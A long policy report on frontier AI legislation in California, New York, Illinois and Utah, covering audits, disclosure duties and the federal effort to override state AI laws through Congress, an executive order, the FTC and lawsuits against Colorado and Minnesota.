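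Labour, civil-society and AI safety groups supported SB 53, as did Anthropic, which had hedged on SB 1047 in 2024. The committee's September 2025 summary of positions listed no AI developers as opponents, so Google, Meta and OpenAI were no longer openly opposed, but trade groups representing large technology companies still were. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted further changes. The committee warned that some groups had not had time to respond to the latest amendments. Among the individual critics of SB 1047, Li shifted most clearly, although she did so by helping to write the report behind SB 53 rather than by endorsing the earlier bill.

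### From private regulators to approved auditors

SB 53 did not settle who would check what developers published. Senator Jerry McNerney had been proposing private checkers in SB 813 since early 2025. The version a Senate committee considered that April would have had the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify individual models. Developers and users of a certified model would have been almost immune from claims for injury or property damage unless they caused the harm intentionally.

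In January 2026, the bill proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission instead, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By July, the bill called for a seven-member commission that would write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for developers who wanted to do better. Encode, an AI safety group, feared that the governor would control too many appointments, so McNerney agreed to give the legislature two of the seats.

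The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. TechNet warned of conflicting standards in different states. Legislators then removed the commission and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate had passed the version with the commission by 31 to 7, and it approved the final bill by 37 to 0.

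Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, the companion bill, proposed a public registry of AI auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. FastDemocracy records that a committee held the bill back days later, on August 29, 2025. Legislators revived it in 2026 and joined it to SB 813, and Newsom signed both on September 9.

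Supporters of SB 813 in July 2026 included several AI safety groups and Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, described the two bills as complementary. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list of supporters in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), although the month before, Anthropic had published a framework that would make independent evaluation compulsory.

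### How private verification works

An auditor seeking state recognition as an independent verification organisation goes through several stages. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the final texts.

1. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency publishes the criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
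2. An auditor applies, with evidence of its expertise, its proposed tests and its plan for handling conflicts of interest. The agency decides whether to approve it.
3. A developer that wants an assessment chooses an auditor and pays it at market rates. The payment cannot depend on the result.
4. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must also be on the registry. The auditor may not examine its own earlier work, and its staff may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit.
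5. The auditor gives the developer a report on any faults, possible repairs and anything it could not examine.
6. If someone later sues the developer, a court can consider an audit that followed the recognised standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

An approved organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly account of its methods and funding. The agency can withdraw approval and can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules. But neither law requires a developer to publish the audit report or fix the faults the auditor finds. A developer could keep an unfavourable report private unless another law or a court requires disclosure.

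To fund the registry, the agency sets registration fees that cannot exceed its reasonable costs. If those costs were $5 million a year and 50 auditors registered, the agency could charge each one up to $100,000, which a small nonprofit tester might struggle to afford. The agency could charge less, but would then need money from elsewhere in the state budget.

### Ball's argument for private governance

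The intellectual case for certification came largely from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to frontier AI. Ball wanted the government to authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Developers could opt in to oversight by one of them. Because nobody yet knew the best way to govern AI, he thought it wiser to test several approaches than to write one into law.

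He also wanted oversight of the company, including its security and research practices, rather than of individual models, which developers update almost weekly.

A developer that met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury or loss) when customers misused its models. Ball compared AI with electricity and telephone networks. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because phones can be misused in too many ways for the company to answer for them all. He thought answering for every misuse would be even harder for a provider of general-purpose intelligence, since nearly any human act could count as a foreseeable use.

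Ball doubted that courts could set good standards for AI development. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so few set a precedent, and victims receive only about half the money awarded. Lawsuits also tend to target the richest company involved. He gave the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured someone in the United States, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was the most to blame.

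Under his proposal, a developer would remain liable for its own carelessness, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. The early version of SB 813 gave much broader protection, covering negligent companies that deployed certified models as well as developers whose customers misused those models.

### Can an auditor be independent of a paying client?

The April 2025 committee analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), warned that certifiers competing for clients would have an incentive to lower their standards, and that legal protection would make even a weak certificate valuable. It gave the example of a company that puts certified software in self-driving cars, notices safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the original bill would have prevented the family from suing either the company or the software's developer.

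The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity opposed the bill on similar grounds. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, added that courts already consider whether a company followed good industry practice, so a company could use a rigorous certification as evidence without special protection. Its members have a financial interest in keeping the right to sue, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

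Ball anticipated a race to the bottom and included safeguards against it, making the government responsible for authorising and overseeing the private bodies. The committee replied that the attorney general might not have enough staff to supervise them. It replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken care unless evidence showed otherwise. The final law keeps only the rule that an audit is relevant evidence, so an auditor's approval no longer prevents injured people from suing.

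SB 813's rule on fees addresses part of the remaining conflict of interest. It bars a developer from withholding an auditor's fee because the developer dislikes the findings, but does not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years would lose $12 million in expected revenue if it were replaced after the first year. The threat of removal from the state's list discourages lenient audits, but only if officials can tell them from good ones.

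Auditors would have less incentive to please developers if the agency assigned them or if they were paid from a common fund, an option that Anthropic's framework included. The framework would also have evaluators publish their reviews so that outsiders could compare them. Like AI developers, listed companies choose and pay their auditors, but American law requires listed companies to have an audit. California does not require AI developers to have one, so a developer that fears a harsh auditor can go without.

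Ball offered legal protection as the reason to opt in, but legislators removed it and kept the system voluntary, so the final design lacks that incentive. The committee's April analysis suggested that a certificate might still be worth having because it would build trust with customers and government buyers. Demand may also come from outside California, since Illinois has passed legislation requiring audits and some members of Congress want to require them too. California's approved auditors could already have methods and experience by the time another law requires their work.

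Business groups had helped create the need for a registry. In their letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations described the auditing industry as "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified professionals who faced consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the lack of such a framework might explain why California had repeatedly failed to require audits. Yet the bill the groups opposed would have supplied part of that framework. They may sincerely have thought it too weak, but they also had a reason to keep the auditing industry undeveloped, since that could make mandatory audits harder to enact.

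### How much the governor decided

Newsom's influence is clearest in the fate of SB 1047. The bill passed both houses despite the industry's campaign against it, and it would have become law if he had not vetoed it. The campaign may have persuaded him to do so.

SB 53 is harder to explain. Its focus on transparency matches the governor's expert report, and legislators had good reason to follow the report after losing a year's work. But the committee attributed the late amendments to opponents' concerns, and dropping the audits went further than the report required. The size threshold survived even though Newsom had criticised it, while the board, the audits and the large penalties, which would have raised costs for developers, disappeared. Lobbyists may have won these concessions in the legislature, or legislators may have expected Newsom to share the lobbyists' objections. Both could be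 true, because a legislator who fears a veto has more reason to satisfy opponents the governor listens to.

The coalitions had more influence on the 2026 bills. Child-safety groups, technology-policy groups and lawyers for injured people attacked SB 813's liability shield, and a Senate committee weakened it more than a year before the bill reached Newsom. A veto was still a real possibility, since Newsom had vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children in October 2025. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, credits Newsom's expert panel with recommending independent evaluations, which gave him a reason to sign. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes a signing statement in which Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government".

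Removing the commission is the only major change that could have come from either side. The Chamber of Commerce had asked for changes to it, and Newsom had already vetoed a bill with a new AI board. Moving the work to the Government Operations Agency also took it away from the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which Newsom had appointed Rohit Chopra, a former federal consumer regulator, to lead. Any amendments the governor's office requested between the July hearing and the final vote on August 30 would be the best evidence of whether he wanted the commission removed.

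## Similar frontier AI bills in New York, Illinois and Utah

California's SB 53 gave legislators in other states a text to copy. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with most of the same duties, but New York added an office to supervise developers and Illinois made audits compulsory. A Republican legislator in Utah wrote a similar bill, but the White House opposed it and the full Utah House never voted on it. In all three states, the main duties were meant for developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, so they concerned the same few companies.

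### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the bill, and two Republican senators joined them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Senate vote was nearly unanimous.

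The June text was closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, developers would have judged that risk themselves, as in SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 19 to sign the bill and did so on condition that legislators amend it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the June text.

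| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Safety plan | Required before release | Required, but not before release |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
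| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Supervision | Existing state authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general |

It is less clear who removed the audits. A New York State Senate draft of June 3, 2025, required annual independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the audit requirement and that it was removed later, in negotiations that industry heavily influenced. But the summary of the passed bill in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) mentions annual reviews of safety protocols but no audits. Legislators therefore probably dropped the audits a few days before the vote, when Hochul did not yet have a bill to negotiate over.

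The definition of a large developer also changed. It was based on a company's spending on computation in the June 3 draft and is based on revenue in the final law. A start-up that had spent $1 billion training frontier models but earned only $50 million a year would have counted as large under the draft, but would not under the final law. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

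New York's draft also defined incidents more broadly. It counted a model acting without a user's request, or the failure of an important control, if the event showed a greater risk of critical harm. Under the final law, most kinds of incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so many near misses may go unreported in New York, as in California.

### The new office and its register

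Hochul's version weakened the duties but gave New York a supervisory office, which California lacks. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the new office will receive incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. It can also write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements, without new legislation. The attorney general sues for the main penalties.

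A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement must identify the company's main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The act sets no separate registration date, so the requirement takes effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. Developers already working in the state will have to file before then.

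The act gives the office no stated ground for refusing a complete statement and does not require it to judge whether a model is safe, so the filing requirement only resembles a licence. A developer that failed to file could owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, which large developers cover between them. If the office cost $6 million a year and 12 companies paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000.

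Moe's theory suggests that the industry's objections would produce a weaker agency, but New York created a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. One possible reason is that the governor chooses the department's head, so the office extends her administration's influence. Moe described presidents adding structure to agencies for a similar purpose.

Hochul also had a stronger bargaining position than the governor in the worked example, who could only accept or reject what legislators sent her. Hochul could name the changes she wanted and veto the bill if legislators refused. Legislators could have overridden a veto with two-thirds of each house, and the Senate's June vote for the bill was well above that, but members who vote for a bill do not always vote to override a veto by a governor of their own party.

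The negotiations were private, so it is hard to separate Hochul's views from those of the companies that lobbied her. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, thanked her for "[a]ligning the RAISE Act largely with California's AI law" and said this would reduce the patchwork of state rules. She may have wanted alignment anyway, since California's SB 53 was already law by December and a company that had prepared for it could meet most of New York's requirements with the same documents.

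### Illinois and compulsory audits

In Illinois, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that legislators had modelled most of it on the California and New York laws. The exception was the requirement for an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, called a significant step beyond both laws.

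Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. A developer must hire an auditor if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework. If a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the auditor can ask for the test records and report any model the company skipped. Without such a promise, the auditor may have nothing to check. The audit makes it harder for companies to break promises without being noticed, but they still decide much of what they promise.

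Developers in Illinois could also have their first audits done by auditors whom no state has approved, because California's criteria for approving auditors are not due until the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

### Why the largest labs accepted it

NYU Stern describes a "fierce tech lobby" against SB 315 that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Trade groups objected over liability, the lack of clear auditing standards and the effect on open-source work, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Anthropic claims to have been the first lab to support the bill, according to the blog anintent, which also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson telling NBC News that legislators had shown "real bipartisan leadership" in advancing it.

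The same blog repeats a report that OpenAI had earlier backed a different Illinois bill, which would have protected labs from liability if their models caused a catastrophe. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that a company might accept audits partly because they are a predictable expense, while a lawsuit over a disaster could threaten its survival.

The large labs had other reasons to accept the bill. They already published safety frameworks, which California required, so the audit was the main addition. It would not begin for 18 months, and Congress might replace the state laws before then. The labs could also present themselves as responsible at fairly low cost, since even a $3 million fine is tiny compared with their revenue. Their support may still have been sincere.

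OpenAI and Anthropic kept supporting SB 315 when it was close to becoming law, which OpenAI had not done with California's SB 1047. That is some evidence of a real change, but it is weaker than it looks because the bill burdens their largest rivals equally. The trade groups' opposition is easier to explain if they also spoke for companies that develop open models or feared that Illinois would later extend the audits to smaller firms.

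WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that AI safety experts considered the Illinois bill the country's leading check on major AI companies. The bill is stronger on auditing than the California and New York laws, which, according to CSIS, leave outside assessment optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it.

### Utah's bill

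Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. The two requirements together could appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to family groups in the Republican Party.

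The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have been stricter than New York's final law in a few places. Developers would have had to report the theft or accidental release of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. They would have had 15 days to report to the state's existing Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or 24 hours to alert the police or another safety agency if lives were in imminent danger. The penalties matched New York's. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

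On January 27 a House committee recommended the bill 8 to 0, with two members absent or not voting, according to its report to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). In his launch statement, carried by Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill. That figure deserves some caution because he published it to promote his own bill, but the committee vote at least suggests that the bill was not controversial at first.

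### The White House letter

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The letter gave no legal reasons. Officials had spoken to Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks, but a source told Axios that they had not offered any changes that would make the bill acceptable. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety.

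The letter had no legal force, and the Utah House could have passed the bill anyway. Instead, Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state making rules that touched on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). His worry had some basis because the safety plans would have covered weapons and cyberattacks. But the bill let developers withhold information to protect national security and let the state office accept equivalent federal reporting instead. If Schultz objected to the details, legislators could have negotiated over them.

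ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, pleaded with state leaders to advance HB 286. Conservatives were divided over the bill. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended it as a measured bill that created no new agency.

The bill died in the House. The legislative history compiled by the Better Utah Institute shows that it never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died there. House leaders returned it to the Rules Committee on March 3, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the bills not passed on March 6. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with HB 438, Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah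 built a shield against AI harm*.

It is unclear whether the letter killed the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, setting it aside on the floor calendar, on February 5, a week before the letter. Federal officials may already have been calling Fiefia by then, so their pressure could still explain the delay. Cabrera reports that Republican leaders in Utah were wary of regulating how companies develop technology, which could also explain it. The White House very likely made the bill's recovery harder, but it is less certain that the bill would have passed without the letter.

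### Fiefia's primary

On June 23, Fiefia defeated Dan McCay, a sitting Republican senator, in the state Senate primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House's opposition to his bill evidently did not destroy his support among Republican voters in his district.

The large margin is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation. Some may have disliked McCay or never heard of HB 286. Fiefia also had other work to campaign on, including a 2025 law that lets people move their social media data to a rival service. McCay never voted on HB 286 because it didn't reach the Senate, so voters could not compare the two men's records on the bill. A survey of the district, or similar results for several candidates elsewhere, could show whether AI mattered.

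### Comparing the three bills

| | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Gounardes and Bores, Democrats | Legislators with support from both parties | Fiefia, a Republican |
| Supporters | Nearly all state senators; Tech:NYC welcomed the amended version | Anthropic and OpenAI | A House committee and parents' groups |
| Opponents | Industry lobbyists, who opposed the stricter text | Technology trade groups | The White House |
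| Who had the decisive authority | Governor Hochul | The legislature and Governor Pritzker | The Utah House and its leaders |
| Powers adopted | Transparency duties, registration and an office that can make rules | Transparency duties and annual audits | None |

CSIS compared these bills with others and concluded that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. New York's experience fits this pattern well, since legislators had to give up the ban on risky releases. But strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because Utah's HB 286 failed even though it required less of developers than SB 315 and had no mandatory audit.

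Party control may help explain the different outcomes. Democrats held the governorship and both houses in New York and Illinois, where officials had little reason to please Trump. Republicans controlled Utah, and their leaders had to weigh a request from a president of their own party. But Democratic control does not guarantee a law. CSIS lists a similar bill in Massachusetts, which Democrats also control, as still at an early stage.

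The bills also faced different circumstances. Utah's session ended a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, while Pritzker signed SB 315 three months after the announcement, when even the White House had considered reviewing models before release. Illinois legislators could copy two finished laws, whereas New York's had passed the first version of their bill before California enacted its own. With only three states and at least this many differences, nobody can say how much the White House's opposition contributed to the result in Utah, or whether the labs' support was necessary in Illinois.

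## The federal campaign to override state AI laws

The White House letter against Utah's bill was part of a wider effort to stop states from regulating AI. Supporters of that effort first asked Congress to ban state regulation. When that failed, President Trump used his control of federal agencies, and the Justice Department took the dispute to court. By late November 2026 Congress had still not overridden state AI laws, but Colorado had rewritten its own, which was the one the administration disliked most.

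### The moratorium in Congress

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks and Kratsios supported it from inside the White House.

The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually require 60 of 100 votes. But every provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes.

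Democrats opposed the moratorium to protect state consumer law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell of Washington cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples. The moratorium would have kept state attorneys general of both parties from enforcing some of their states' laws. Republican governors objected over child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their states' AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Populists such as Hawley and Bannon distrusted the companies asking for the moratorium. The Consumer Federation of America, whose members called their senators, described it as a gift to the industry. These groups disagreed about much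 of AI policy, but to oppose the moratorium they only had to agree that states should be free to act.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years, but abandoned it in less than 24 hours. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate in remarks that IAPP quoted, pointing out that the states had passed laws while Congress had not. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against it.

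That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for the amendment. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium gained little by defending it. If all 47 Democrats and independents wanted it removed, they needed only four Republicans for a majority. Republican leaders had even fewer votes to spare on the full budget bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50 with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy. A single Republican supporter who refused to accept the moratorium could have defeated the president's most important bill.

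House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump wanted them to succeed. But a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven senators from outside the Republican party would have had to agree, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. Addicting Info reported in October 2026 that no later attempt to use a must-pass bill had succeeded either.

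### Executive Order 14365, part by part

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the defence-bill attempt failed. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate conduct outside their borders. It singles out only Colorado's law.

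| Part of the order | What Trump told officials to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | Supported xAI's suit against Colorado; part of a larger task force since autumn 2026 |
| List of "onerous" laws | The Commerce Department names them within 90 days | Two months late in May 2026 |
| Broadband condition | Commerce withholds leftover broadband money from states on the list | Could not apply to any state without the list |
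| Disclosure standard | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national standard that displaces conflicting state ones | Had not begun by May 2026 |
| Deception policy | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its consumer law displaces state AI laws | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Legislation | White House advisers draft a uniform national law | A four-page framework in March 2026 |

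Commerce's delay held up other parts of the order. Its list, due on March 11, would determine which states lost money, and the FCC's 90-day deadline would start only when Commerce published it. National Law Review found in May that Commerce had not finished the list.

The broadband condition could hurt a state more than the moratorium would have. It covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after states have paid to build networks. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) put these funds at about $21 billion, 42 times the sum in Cruz's version. But Congress had already set the terms of the broadband programme, so a state that lost money could argue in court that the president had no power to add another condition. This seems to be why the order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows. Trump also told other agencies to consider withholding grants from states with conflicting laws unless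 the states agreed not to enforce those laws.

The FCC's role may matter most to frontier developers, because a weaker federal standard could displace many of the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois. But Congress has never expressly given the FCC authority over AI models, so any such standard would face its own lawsuit.

The order protects some state laws, but only from the proposed legislation. The advisers drafting it were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own AI purchases. The task force had no such restriction and could sue over a child-safety law if the attorney general thought it unlawful.

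The advisers' framework came out on March 20, 2026. In it, they asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, and opposed state laws on how companies develop models. The framework had no legal effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

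### What an order can do to a state law

Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and agency regulations authorized by Congress override conflicting state law. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with the laws that deregulated airlines and set national limits on car pollution. In both cases Congress decided to displace state rules, whereas Trump had to persuade judges that particular state laws were already illegal.

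EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, made the same objection the week Trump signed the order, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". That is correct, but it does not dispose of the order, because the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law on constitutional grounds. The administration has relied on several:

- **Interstate commerce.** States may not place excessive burdens on trade with other states. This argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere.
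- **Free speech.** A law that makes a company publish information, or change what its model writes, may compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. Judges have long allowed some compulsory disclosures, such as product warnings, so much depends on what the law requires.
- **Equal protection.** The Justice Department argues that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes makes companies treat people differently by race and sex.
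- **Conflict with existing federal law.** If a company cannot obey both a federal statute and a state one, the federal statute prevails.

Of these, the free speech argument is probably the most serious threat to disclosure laws like California's SB 53. The order directed Commerce to look for reporting duties that might violate the First Amendment.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that uses the last of these grounds. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission argues that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answer a model can give, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal deceives them, even if a state law required the steering. The commission concludes that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme. Mondaq's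 *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that honest errors, or hallucinations, do not count as deception by themselves.

If a state required companies to adjust a hiring model so that it rejected fewer qualified women, the FTC's theory is that an employer buying the model might wrongly believe it ranked candidates on accuracy alone. But Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the commission would let a company avoid liability by prominently disclosing what its model is designed to achieve. Disclosure would therefore remove most of the conflict, because the company could comply with both laws. To establish a conflict, the commission would have to show that no realistic disclosure could correct the employer's impression.

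EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal because the government should not be an "arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Westword that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption" (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The proposal also has little bearing on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not require a model to give different answers.

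### Colorado changes its law before a judge rules

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered any company whose AI, frontier or not, helped make important decisions about people, such as who got a job, a loan or medical care. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in outcomes between groups. Legislators had already postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026.

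xAI sued on April 9, 2026, claiming among other things that the law would make it redesign its Grok model to express Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that it had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules. It made the equal-protection argument and added that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

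Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement by approving a deal between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), xAI agreed to wait for the state's detailed rules before asking for an injunction, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the court ruled on that request. News reports described this as a court blocking the law, but no court had decided whether the law was constitutional.

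Colorado legislators introduced a replacement law on May 1 and passed it within days, by 57 to 6 in one house and 34 to 1 in the other. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the compulsory impact assessments. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision covered by the law. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company must explain the system's part in it within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human review. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $20,000 per violation. EPIC objected that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

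The lawsuits were only part of the reason Colorado replaced its AI law. Polis had convened a working group to revise the old law months before xAI sued, and the replacement followed the group's recommendations. Business groups and even some consumer advocates had criticised the original since 2024. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) lists the lawsuits first among the causes, and they probably made it harder for defenders of the old law to hold out for more, but legislators also had to act before June 30. The administration got most of what it wanted without winning in court, although the decision still belonged to Colorado's legislature and governor. In October the case was still open, and the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on the new law's rules for October 26, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid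 Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### A ruling without reasons

The campaign's clearest success in court came in Minnesota, over a law even further from frontier oversight. In 2026 the state banned tools that let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. Only one legislator in either house voted against the ban. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reported that the Justice Department supported xAI in August with a court filing that called the ban too broad.

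On September 4, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis suspended it for the duration of xAI's appeal. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The order therefore gives other courts almost no guidance on state AI laws, and xAI's free-speech claim did not involve the question of whether federal law displaces them.

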